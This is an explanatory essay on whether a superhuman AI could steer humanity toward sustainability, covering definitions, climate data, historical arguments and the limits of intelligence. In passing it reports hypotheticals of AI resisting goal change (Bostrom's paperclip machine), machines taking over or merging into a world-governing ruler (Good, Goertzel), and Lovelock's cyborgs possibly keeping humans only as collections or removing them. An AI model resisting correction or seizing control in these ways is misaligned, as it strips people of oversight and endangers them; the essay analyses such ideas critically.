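# Could a Superhuman AI Guide Humanity Toward Sustainability?

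## What strong AI, superintelligence and sustainability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the technology of machines that do intellectual work, and sustainability is the ability of something valued to last. Some scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies have argued that a machine with far more mental capacity and computing power than people could steer science, technology and policy toward a way of life that can last. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "strong AI" and "sustainability" mean, because each term has been used in more than one sense, and a claim that holds in one sense may fail in another.

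### Strong AI, superintelligence and compute

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used the phrase "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program would really understand things, as people do. He thought the claim false. Kondratenko, Kondratenko and Kamberov (2025), in *May AI be sustainable?*, retell his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook in her own language. Her answers may be faultless, but she still doesn't know what they mean, and Searle held that a computer understands no more than she does. Kondratenko and colleagues find his argument debatable because it assumes that nothing can understand unless it works much as a human brain does.

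Engineers mostly use "strong AI" to mean an artificial system that can do any intellectual work a person can do, which is the sense that matters here. Such a system is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system could be strong AI in this sense but not in the other. If Searle was right, a program might design a better, working battery without understanding what a battery is.

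Nearly all AI so far has been narrow, meaning it is good at some tasks and useless at others. Kondratenko and colleagues define AI broadly enough to include a pocket calculator. Narrow systems can outperform people at specific tasks, and the same paper cites programs that spot early breast and prostate cancer better than specialists do, but such programs could not draft a fisheries policy. Generality is harder to test for than skill at one task. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for human in conversation, and in 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33 percent of its judges. Kondratenko and colleagues count that as a pass, but it seems a better reason to distrust the test, since people readily excuse gaps in a foreign boy's answers.

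A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The cancer programs are superhuman but not superintelligent. A strong AI that matched a competent professional in every field would not be superintelligent either, at least if there were only one of it.

The number of strong AIs that could exist, and the speed at which they could work, depend on compute, the amount of calculation available to train and run a system. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits the examples it receives. More compute allows more internal numbers and more examples, which has generally produced more capable systems. After training, more compute lets a system work longer on a problem, compare many solutions, or run as many copies at once. If a strong AI equalled one good hydrologist and needed one rack of machines,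 a thousand racks would provide the equivalent of a thousand hydrologists working around the clock. They might get through the published literature in an afternoon, but they would still not know how much water lies in an aquifer that nobody has surveyed. The copies would also share any mistaken belief the original had about aquifers.

How close present systems are to strong AI is disputed. Kondratenko and colleagues, writing in 2025, still class this decade's chatbots and picture generators as narrow AI, although they note that ChatGPT has passed the Turing test under conditions designed to be hard. Critics object that such programs can't make anything truly original because they depend on material that people made first. Kondratenko and colleagues reply with the philosopher John Locke, who held that the mind has no ideas until the senses supply them, so people too may only be reworking what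 they have taken in. They concede that a single piece of AI output can look creative but many pieces together look alike. A judgement made in 2025 may not fit the systems of late 2026. Still, strong AI must be able to do "any intellectual work a person can do", and a convincing conversation or a handsome picture is not enough to meet that standard.

### What it takes to be sustainable

Most discussion of sustainability still starts from a definition published in 1987 by the United Nations' World Commission on Environment and Development (WCED), chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. *Our Common Future*, better known as the Brundtland report, defines sustainable development as development that meets the needs of people now alive and leaves later generations able to meet theirs. It gives priority to the needs of the world's poor. It also says that the limits on what the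 environment can provide depend partly on technology and social organisation, so they can move. Growing knowledge can raise the load that a resource base can bear, according to the report, but ultimate limits remain.

If knowledge moves the limits, a very able machine that produces knowledge quickly might move them a long way. But the definition also includes social organisation, which is harder to invent.

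The definition also leaves its users to specify what should last and for how long. A fishing company, a fish stock and a fishing village may each last at the expense of the other two, and a practice that could continue for fifty years may be ruinous over five hundred. Which of the three ought to last is an ethical question that a definition cannot settle.

Sustainability is usually divided into three pillars: environmental, economic and social. Kondratenko and colleagues trace this scheme to the economist Edward Barbier in 1987, citing *Three pillars of sustainability* (Purvis, Mao and Robinson, 2019). But Purvis, Mao and Robinson found no single point of origin. They found that the idea emerged gradually from social and ecological criticism of the economic order. The scheme treats the pillars as equally important. For a technology, Kondratenko and colleagues turn them into three measures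 over its whole life: safety, cost-efficiency and environmental efficiency. People often mistake environmental efficiency for sustainability itself.

"Could a Superhuman AI Guide Humanity Toward Sustainability?" illustrates the mistake with the Vasa, a warship built in Sweden in 1627. Her description could come from a shipping company's brochure for 2050: a specialised vessel with no emissions, advanced wind propulsion, an energy-efficient hull, the best equipment for its task and fine decoration. She sank on her maiden voyage after sailing about 1,300 metres, with the loss of 30 to 50 lives. King Gustavus Adolphus had supervised the design and wanted the biggest sails, many cannon and the most impressive ornament. The resulting ship could not right herself once she heeled over.

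Kondratenko and colleagues conclude that a good system is a trade-off among its parts, and that combining parts perfected separately need not produce one. The Vasa is a little too easy as an example for the three pillars, because a ship that sinks is obviously flawed. Its perfect environmental score also depends on counting only emissions under sail and ignoring the oaks felled to build it. Still, the example shows that low emissions and the capacity to last are separate properties. A planner instructed only to minimise emissions could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a system that does not last.

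Equal pillars leave one matter undecided, which is whether a gain under one can pay for a loss under another. Economists put the question in terms of capital. Let *N* be the value of a country's natural capital (forests, soils, fish, minerals, a steady climate) and *M* the value of what its people have made, their skills included. Weak sustainability requires only that *N* + *M* should not fall. Strong sustainability requires that certain parts of *N* should not fall, whatever happens to *M*. (This "strong" has nothing to do with strong AI.)

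Suppose a country starts with *N* at 100 and *M* at 200. It clears forest worth 40 and puts the proceeds into ports and schools worth 50. The total rises from 300 to 310, so the country has done well by the weak standard. But *N* has dropped to 60, and if the forest was holding the soil on the hillsides, which ports and schools cannot do, the country has failed by the strong standard. Adding *N* and *M* also requires a common unit for forests and schools, and defenders of strong sustainability deny that any price could express the worth of something with no substitute.

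The WCED used both standards without naming either. It allowed people to use minerals and fossil fuels if acceptable substitutes arrived before the stock ran out, and to harvest forests and fish no faster than they grow back. But it held that development must not endanger the atmosphere, waters, soils or living beings, and noted that an extinct species is not renewable. This mixture is sensible, but it is hard to decide which goods are replaceable, and invention can change the answer. Farmers once depended on nitrate from the deserts of Chile, until chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Farmers now use so much of this substitute that surplus nitrogen pollutes rivers and coasts.

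### Where the planet stands

Planetary boundaries are nine estimated limits on human pressure on the Earth, meant to put numbers on the goods that have no substitute. Their baseline is the fairly steady conditions of the last 11,700 years or so, in which farming and cities arose. Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reviews the boundaries every year. Its latest review, Planetary Health Check (2026), finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine.

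Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists them. Four are in the zone of high risk:

- climate change;
- the integrity of the biosphere, which includes the loss of species;
- the flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus;
- "novel entities", such as synthetic chemicals and plastics.

Land change, freshwater change and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. All seven processes that have exceeded their limits are getting worse. Only the ozone layer and the level of fine particles in the air remain within their limits, though ozone recovery has slowed and some regions, including South Asia, have too many particles.

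The count is based on thirteen indicators, one or two for each boundary. For climate, scientists track the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause. For the biosphere, they track how fast species die out and the share of natural plant growth that people take. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of lasting damage, but it doesn't show when a collapse would happen. The WCED commissioners expected many limits to appear as rising costs rather than sudden losses. The Potsdam scientists worry more about tipping points, past which a change feeds itself and may be irreversible. If they are right, some mistakes will be impossible to undo, even with a superhuman AI's advice.

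Climate change has the most detailed records. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the latest Emissions Gap Report from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the world emitted greenhouse gases equal to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is about 0.16 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small and too uncertain to show which way emissions are heading. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 percent. Lower emissions from land use offset this rise, in part because wildfires released less, which had little to do with government policy. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016.

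The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections. Current policies could bring 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and more after that. The figure falls to 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current pledges and keep up similar efforts afterwards, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. UNEP no longer expects the world to hold warming to 1.5°C, the safer of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, without a substantial overshoot. In the best scenario it still considers, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

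That path requires emissions to fall by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2025. The pledges would cut them by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. To get back down to 1.5°C, people would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air and store it for good. That is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate.

Part of the change since last year's edition comes from accounting. NDTV reports that the outlook has worsened because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and because UNEP revised past emissions upward. Mail & Guardian points out that removing the American pledge also makes the gap between pledges and policies look narrower, although governments have done little to close it. Governments could avoid 0.7°C of warming, the difference between 2.8°C and 2.1°C, by keeping promises they have already made.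 Getting from 2.1°C back to 1.5°C would require new promises, and carbon removal on a scale that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

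## The argument and its premises

### From Good to Altman

The hope that a thinking machine might solve problems of this size is almost as old as the computer. Irving John Good, a British statistician, broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War and helped run some of the first electronic computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

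He soon added politics. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good predicted that machines with the right motives would make "useful political and economic suggestions". They would need to, because they would cause trouble of their own: by ending disease they would bring overpopulation, and the robots they designed would put people out of work. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which he called "a possible route to world government". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor of the book added a doubt at the end of the chapter. Some scientific problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time, and people might get clues from experiences that nobody could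 translate into machine language. (The editor's example was psychical research, where progress has remained slow.)

Good's best-known version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His term means much the same as superintelligence. Good reasoned that since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better ones than people can, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Most people who quote that sentence leave out its ending. As Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends, thinks Good had the arms race, pollution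 and war in mind when he wrote of survival. In 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, could eliminate disease, poverty and "environmental destruction". Assuming such nanotechnology is generous, since the ability to rearrange matter at will would make waste easy to deal with. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to be better than people at judging which policies would lead to which results. If people were unsure how to value those results, they could ask it what they would have thought after long and careful reflection.

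All this depended on giving the machine the right top goal at the start. Bostrom argued that a friendly goal would then last, because a machine whose goal is *X* has a reason to refuse any change that would make its goal *Y*. He recognised that a bad goal would last for the same reason, and gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal.

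In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised that "pollution will be stopped". A sceptical draft chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, quotes this as an example of treating great intelligence as close to omnipotence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) list environmental sustainability among the fields in which a superintelligence might speed up invention, but they assume rather than argue that such a machine will arrive. They also warn that it might discover cheap ways to destroy humanity, which governments could contain only with new and extreme kinds of agreement and surveillance. This could be a harder collective-action problem than the one the machine eased.

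Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate", founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he reasoned that "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" would give people both great ideas and the means to carry them out. Abundant energy could run a plant that takes carbon dioxide out of the air, but it can't make a government pay for the plant. The energy would also have to be clean, and a world with abundant clean energy would already have solved much of the climate problem.

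Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (2024). Three thousand days from the date of Altman's essay is December 2032, nearly two years after the first deadline on UNEP's best remaining path. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has concluded that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should therefore bet on AI.

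Altman's 2025 essay on the "gentle singularity" made a broader promise. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) reports that he believed digital superintelligence was close and expected faster science and higher productivity to improve the quality of life enormously. In April 2026, OpenAI addressed what governments should do about superintelligence in a 13-page policy paper. According to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), the company said the world must rethink everything from taxes to the length of the workday. Critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI wants people to start work on the upheaval beforehand, whereas Good had expected the machines to advise people on the upheaval they caused.

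Some people who hope machines will help don't expect a single superior mind. Bratton, in *Planetary Sapience*, describes the world's satellites, cables and data centres as part of an intelligence that is both human and mechanical. He credits this intelligence with discovering climate change, which took extensive measurement and calculation. He now wants people to use it for a deliberate "terraforming" of the Earth, partly through automation and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), but still for human purposes. His example supports the hope that computing can supply knowledge, but emissions have kept rising for decades since climate change was discovered.

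### Eight premises

These writers emphasise different parts of one argument. Set out in full, it has eight premises:

- Capacity: people can build a system that greatly exceeds them in the intellectual work that sustainability requires.
- Knowledge: the system can find out what people need to know about nature and society, in time for them to use it.
- Technology: its inventions, added to existing ones, can bring total human pressure on the Earth down to a level that lasts.
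- Policy: it can work out measures that would achieve this, and people will adopt them and keep to them.
- Goal: someone can specify what the system should sustain, for whom and for how long.
- Reliability: the system will pursue that goal and give sound guidance, and people will be able to tell whether it does.
- Authority: the system can hold whatever power its role requires both legitimately and safely.
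- Cost: the benefits will exceed the emissions, delay and risks involved in building and running it.

If all eight premises hold, a superhuman AI could guide humanity to a sustainable way of life. If one fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the others hold. Suppose the task is to save a single stock of cod. Without capacity, there is no superhuman system to consult. Without knowledge, the system can't determine how many cod there are. It might know the exact number but lack a net that lets the young fish escape, or have that net and a perfect set of quotas that every fleet ignores.

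Or the fleets may obey, but the owners may have told the system to sustain the fishing company, which does best by selling the last of the cod and investing in property. Even with the right goal, the system might misplace a decimal point in a calculation that nobody can check. If its goal and calculations are both right, it might still order the boats into harbour without the authority to do so, and the villages might revolt. Finally, the plan might work, but too late to save the cod.

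Good paid most attention to capacity, and he saw early that the machine's goal and control over it would matter. Bostrom addressed most of the premises. Altman's sentence about the climate relies on capacity and technology and doesn't address the others. A strong case for one premise does little to support the next. For example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects great things of AI but has argued that a lack of intelligence is often not what limits progress on a problem.

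*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* challenges the capacity premise with a dilemma. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with the climate. A more modest machine could arrive sooner but might lack the abilities needed to solve the problem. The chapter supports this by pointing out that bats, bees and chimpanzees are clever in different ways. There may therefore be no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could rank above people, and a machine that is good with language may not be good at science or diplomacy.

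The point about animals is a good one, and it is why the capacity premise refers to the work that sustainability requires rather than to intelligence in general. The dilemma is less convincing, because a system could be more capable than a human chemist without being the greatest possible mind, and such a system might design a much better catalyst. The chapter's evidence about the failings of AI systems also comes from work published in 2024 or earlier, which is old for this field.

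### Four roles

The number of premises the argument needs depends on the system's job. There are four main possibilities, in rising order of power. A research tool answers people's scientific and technical questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. An adviser recommends what to do. A planner draws up detailed plans and runs parts of them, such as a power grid or a system of fishing quotas, within limits that people set and can change. A ruler makes binding decisions that people cannot overturn.

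| Premise | Research tool | Adviser | Planner | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | In one field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | This or technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology | This or knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

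A research tool needs to be only partly reliable, because people can test many of its answers. If it proposes a new battery, chemists can build one and see whether it holds a charge, though they can't test a forecast for 2100 this way. An adviser can do without new technology, since it might recommend a tax or a quota that works with existing equipment. It also depends less on the goal premise than a planner does, because it can set out what would follow from several goals and let people choose, while a planner has to act on one. The planner's authority is partial because people can take it back.

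The chance that the required premises hold can depend heavily on the AI's role. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise independently has a 90 percent chance of being true. A ruler requires all eight, so its chance is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. A research tool requires capacity, reliability and cost, plus either knowledge or technology. The chance that at least one of those last two holds is 1 − 0.1², or 99 percent, so the tool's chance is 0.9³ × 0.99, or about 72 percent, even if premises it needs only in part are counted as needed in full.

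The premises are not independent. A more capable system would probably be better at science, invention and policy all at once, which raises the odds, but it would also be harder for people to check, which lowers them.

A "no" in the table means that someone other than the system has to do the work. A research tool might invent a cheap way of storing carbon dioxide, but people would still have to pay for it, agree where to put the carbon dioxide and stop treating storage as a reason to burn more coal. The conclusion is weaker for a research tool than for a ruler, because a tool can help people move toward sustainability without guiding them there.

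The same writer may have several roles in mind. A research tool could mostly meet Altman's hopes for science. Good's 1962 machine begins as an adviser that makes useful suggestions, but it looks more like a ruler once it has merged with its Russian counterpart and opened a route to world government. Bostrom would let people delegate decisions as well as investigations, which suits a planner and perhaps a ruler. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has openly proposed something close to a ruler, an "AI nanny" that would watch over humanity.

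### Lovelock's cyborgs

James Lovelock, the British chemist and inventor, thought that nobody would need to give superintelligent machines their goal. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth and everything living on it as one self-regulating system. Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* quotes the two propositions in which he and Sidney Epton presented it publicly in 1975: life exists only because conditions on Earth happen to suit it, and life itself creates and maintains those conditions. In *Novacene*, published in 2019, Lovelock extended the idea to superintelligent machines.

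Lovelock's argument starts with the sun, which is slowly getting hotter. Living things keep the Earth cooler than it would otherwise be by taking carbon dioxide out of the air and evaporating water. The NZ Herald reports the example of a conifer, which evaporation keeps cooler than a slate roof on a hot day. Lovelock worried less about the steady warming than about a sudden shock on top of it. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract published by The MIT Press Reader, he argued that an asteroid or a volcano could kill so much life that the survivors could not restore the system, and the planet would soon become too hot to live on.

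Lovelock expected present AI systems to give rise to independent electronic beings, which he called cyborgs although they would have no human parts. They would also need a cool planet, but he thought they could not keep it cool alone, so they would have to preserve organic life and work with it. In the Nautilus extract *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, he concluded that people and machines would not go to war, because "we need each other. Gaia will keep the peace". The review *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* quotes a larger claim, that electronic life "alone can guide Gaia through the astronomical crises now imminent".

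If Lovelock is right, the argument doesn't need the goal premise, because the cyborgs would want a cool Earth for their own sake. Nobody would have to grant them authority either, since they would already have it. The argument would need the cyborgs' interests to coincide with people's, instead of needing the cyborgs to be reliable. That depends on whether machines need a living planet, how cool they need it to be, and whether a planet cool enough for them would suit anyone else.

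The cyborgs might not always need living things. Clarke (2019), in *Gaia as Cyborg*, describes this need as one they would have "at least at first". Lovelock wondered whether they might ask why they should stay on Earth, or replace plants with electronic light collectors. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* adds that he thought they would probably use geoengineering as well. A superintelligence that could shade the planet with reflective particles and scrub the air with machinery would have less use for forests. The argument therefore works best for machines that aren't very superhuman, since more capable ones would need plants less.

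Live Forever Club's *James Lovelock predicts the Anthropocene may quickly be replaced by the Novacene* (2019) notes that cyborgs would need neither oxygen nor water and might decide to remake the Earth's ecosystem. Oxygen rusts iron in damp conditions, so a machine choosing an atmosphere to suit itself might prefer one without oxygen, which plants and algae produce and people need to breathe.

Machines can also stand far more heat than people can. Ordinary computer chips are commonly rated for surroundings of up to 70°C, and some of those made for cars and aircraft for up to 125°C. A healthy person resting in the shade may die within hours if the air stays at 35°C and fully humid. Ten degrees of global warming would probably make large inhabited regions deadly in summer, but most chips would still work. Heat does shorten chips' lives and raise the cost of cooling them, so machines would have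 some reason to prefer a milder climate, but they could get one by moving somewhere colder, such as Greenland. Lovelock's runaway overheating would threaten machines as well as people, but machines could have a motive to prevent it without having one to hold warming to 1.5°C, or even to 2.8°C.

Electronics work well in the cold, but a cool planet would not necessarily be good for people. At the height of the last ice age, the world was only about 6°C colder than before industry, yet ice covered Canada and much of northern Europe. A cool planet could also be full of plastic and surplus nitrogen, since temperature is only part of what the planetary boundaries cover.

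Even a planet that kept its forests and mild climate might not have many people on it, because trees cool the planet and people, on balance, warm it. In a Science Focus interview, James Lovelock said that people serve a function more through their intelligence than their metabolism. A superintelligence would take over that function. He accepted that the cyborgs might keep "collections of live humans", much as people now go to Kew Gardens to look at the plants. Few people would call this guidance, even though it would sustain the species.

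The speed of the machines raises another difficulty. Lovelock told Discover, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. The sun's final overheating of the Earth would therefore seem an eternity away to them, and they "may not worry" about it. At 10,000 times human speed, the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would feel like 740,000 years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Thinking faster would not in itself make a machine patient enough to plan that far ahead.

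Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022) objects that Gaia can keep the peace only if she literally exists as a power in the world. Lovelock's argument doesn't need this, since machines could depend on forests whether or not the Earth is in any sense alive. But depending on the planet does not guarantee taking good care of it. People have always depended on a habitable planet, yet they have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, in part because each country gains by leaving the effort to others. Many separate cyborgs could face the same collective-action problem. If they merged into one, as Good expected his machines to do, that problem would disappear, but no other machine could restrain the merged one if it decided that the planet would be easier to cool without people.

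## Could a superhuman system supply the missing knowledge?

Any use of a superhuman machine depends on someone being able to build it, and most uses also require it to discover things people don't know. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argued briefly that greater brain power would bring this knowledge. He reasoned that every theory and invention so far has come from a human brain, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, and a better brain should raise that limit.

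In his blog post *Superintelligence*, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees no reason why people couldn't build machines at least as intelligent as themselves, since human brains show that such intelligence is possible. He is also confident that machines could surpass people, because they would have more memory and data and fewer of the biases that evolution left in human reasoning. But he thinks it far from certain that they could be vastly more intelligent. The capacity premise depends on a large gap between machine and human intelligence, so on Bengio's view it is plausible but open. The way in which the machine is superior also matters.

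### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence describes three kinds of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, just as chimpanzees can't do algebra however long they try. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that a quality superintelligence must think at least as fast as a typical person.

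One example is the search for a cheap material that captures carbon dioxide from the air. A good one would bind carbon dioxide but not water vapour, release the carbon dioxide with little heating, survive thousands of cycles and contain nothing rare.

Speed would help with reading and calculation. According to the summary, electronic components are ten million times as fast as neurons. A system that thought only a million times faster than a chemist would do a year of the chemist's thinking in about 32 seconds. But it would still have to wait for furnace tests to finish, and a one-day test would seem to it to take about 2,700 years.

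A million copies would help chemists with the search because each could examine a different family of compounds. But copies are less useful when each step depends on the one before, and even a simple search may not divide well. The summary gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where one person working at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people find it only a bit sooner than one.

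Science may have run into this already. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* claimed, from unpublished counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The reader blamed a shortage of attention, since scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read what others have cited. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy experiments had run out. The work that won the Nobel Prize required a flake of graphene and a few wires. Within several years, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless layers of different materials and attaching wires at exact points.

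If limited attention is what holds researchers back, machines should do better than people, because copies that share memories don't need to read one another's papers. But machines would also be left with the harder experiments if the easy ones have already been done.

A machine with higher-quality intelligence might make easy discoveries that everyone has missed. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Similarly, some old journal may describe a carbon-capture material that a chemist wanted for something else. But nobody knows how many such discoveries remain, or how to measure quality well enough to say that a machine has twice as much of it.

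Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast system could design a better one. But all three would be doing intellectual work, which would not shorten the time the furnace takes.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He argues that people should likewise ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five things would still limit it, all of which affect Earth science: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints and the laws of physics.

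Slow experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose the carbon-capture material would take people ten years to develop, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for tests. A system that thinks *s* times faster would need 6/*s* + 4 years. With *s* at 10, that is 4.6 years. With *s* at 1,000, it is four years and about two days. Even unlimited speed of thought would leave the four years of tests, making the project only two and a half times faster. If work started in late 2026, the material would be ready in late 2030, when emissions should already have fallen by 18 percent on UNEP's best remaining path.

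Several readers who replied to Amodei on the forum LessWrong thought he had given these limits too much weight. One doubted that anyone could be sure the limits were unavoidable, since a system might put more thought into a topic than all of civilisation has so far. Another expected human-like robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. They are partly right, because a clever experimenter can run many tests side by side or heat a sample so that it ages faster. Amodei himself expects intelligence to find more ways around the obstacles over time. But a sample takes just as long to wear out even if a robot loads it faster, and a test at high temperature may miss a fault that appears only in the cold. Some of the Earth's processes are slower still. An experiment on how a forest recovers from drought takes about as long as the trees take to recover.

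When data are missing, more thought may not help at all. Amodei's example is particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, likewise argues that an AI model can't learn from data that don't exist, however large the model is. He thinks this matters little for routine tasks that people already do, but a great deal for discovering anything new. He also thinks that present systems waste much of the data they have, because learning something new tends to destroy what they learned before. A better system could therefore learn more from existing records, within limits.

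*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI could do for sustainability research in eight areas, including oceans, fresh water and cities. It draws on a workshop with more than 20 scientists and an AI-assisted review of over 8,500 publications, and concludes that AI has "vast potential" to speed up the field. Google DeepMind, an AI company, paid for the workshop and employs two of the contributors, which is a reason to look at particular results before accepting this conclusion.

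One of the three uses they describe is collecting and generating data, which are very different activities. A program collects data when it picks out bird calls from a thousand hours of forest recordings. If it fills a blank on a map with a likely value, it is generating data, and that value is a guess. The guess may be good, but a superintelligence should not mistake it for a measurement.

There are many blanks. Surveyors have mapped only about a quarter of the seabed in any detail. Biologists have named around two million species and suspect that there are several million more. Direct, continuous records of carbon dioxide in the air begin in 1958. Nobody measured the temperature of the deep Pacific in 1750, and nobody can go back to do it now, although the chemistry of old shells preserves some clues. (Other information exists only in people's heads, such as the payment a skipper would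 accept to stay in port.)

New instruments may be the best hope of filling the gaps in knowledge. Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from a few new tools and techniques, and that a larger number of talented researchers could invent them at at least ten times the present rate. Satellites have been such a tool in Earth science. Since 2002, pairs of them have tracked changes in groundwater by measuring tiny changes in gravity, which lets scientists follow the depletion of aquifers that have too few wells. A superhuman system might think of many more such methods, but someone would still have to build and launch the satellites and wait several years for a trend to appear.

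Human constraints also slow Earth science, often for good reasons. There is only one atmosphere, and people may not want anyone to experiment on it. In 2021, after Sámi leaders and environmental groups objected, the Swedish Space Corporation called off a balloon flight for Harvard researchers studying ways to dim sunlight. The flight would have tested equipment and released nothing into the air.

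Amodei illustrates the limits set by the laws of physics with the phrase "pudding does not unstir". People can separate carbon dioxide from the air, but only by using energy. The minimum per unit of gas is *RT* ln(1/*x*), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *x* is the share of carbon dioxide in the air, now about 0.00043. At room temperature this comes to roughly 120 kilowatt-hours a tonne. Removing the 320 billion tonnes required to return to 1.5°C would take at least 38,000 billion kilowatt-hours, more than all the world's power stations generate in a year. Existing capture plants use at least ten times the minimum, so there is plenty of room for improvement, but no invention could go below that minimum.

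### Chaos and the weather

Amodei's remaining limit, complexity, includes chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. Weather is the best-known example. Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and their errors grow the further ahead they predict.

A forecast lasts for *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*), where *e* is the size of the error at the start, *E* is the size at which the forecast becomes useless, and *d* is the time an error takes to double. If errors double every two days and a superhuman system makes the starting measurements a thousand times more precise, the forecast lasts 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20, days longer. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To extend the forecast by a year, the system would have to make the starting errors about 10⁵⁵ times smaller.

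Two days is a reasonable doubling time. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI weather models, gives doubling times of about 1.5 to 2.3 days, which would change the 20 days to between 15 and 23. Other estimates have been much longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 computer model in which errors took five days to double. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory guarantees predictability will eventually run out but doesn't give the rate.

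The calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes that small errors double no faster than large ones. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some fluids can be predicted only up to a fixed time ahead, however small the starting error, unless it is zero. Errors in the smallest gusts grow fastest and spread to slightly larger eddies, then to larger ones, and eventually to whole storms.

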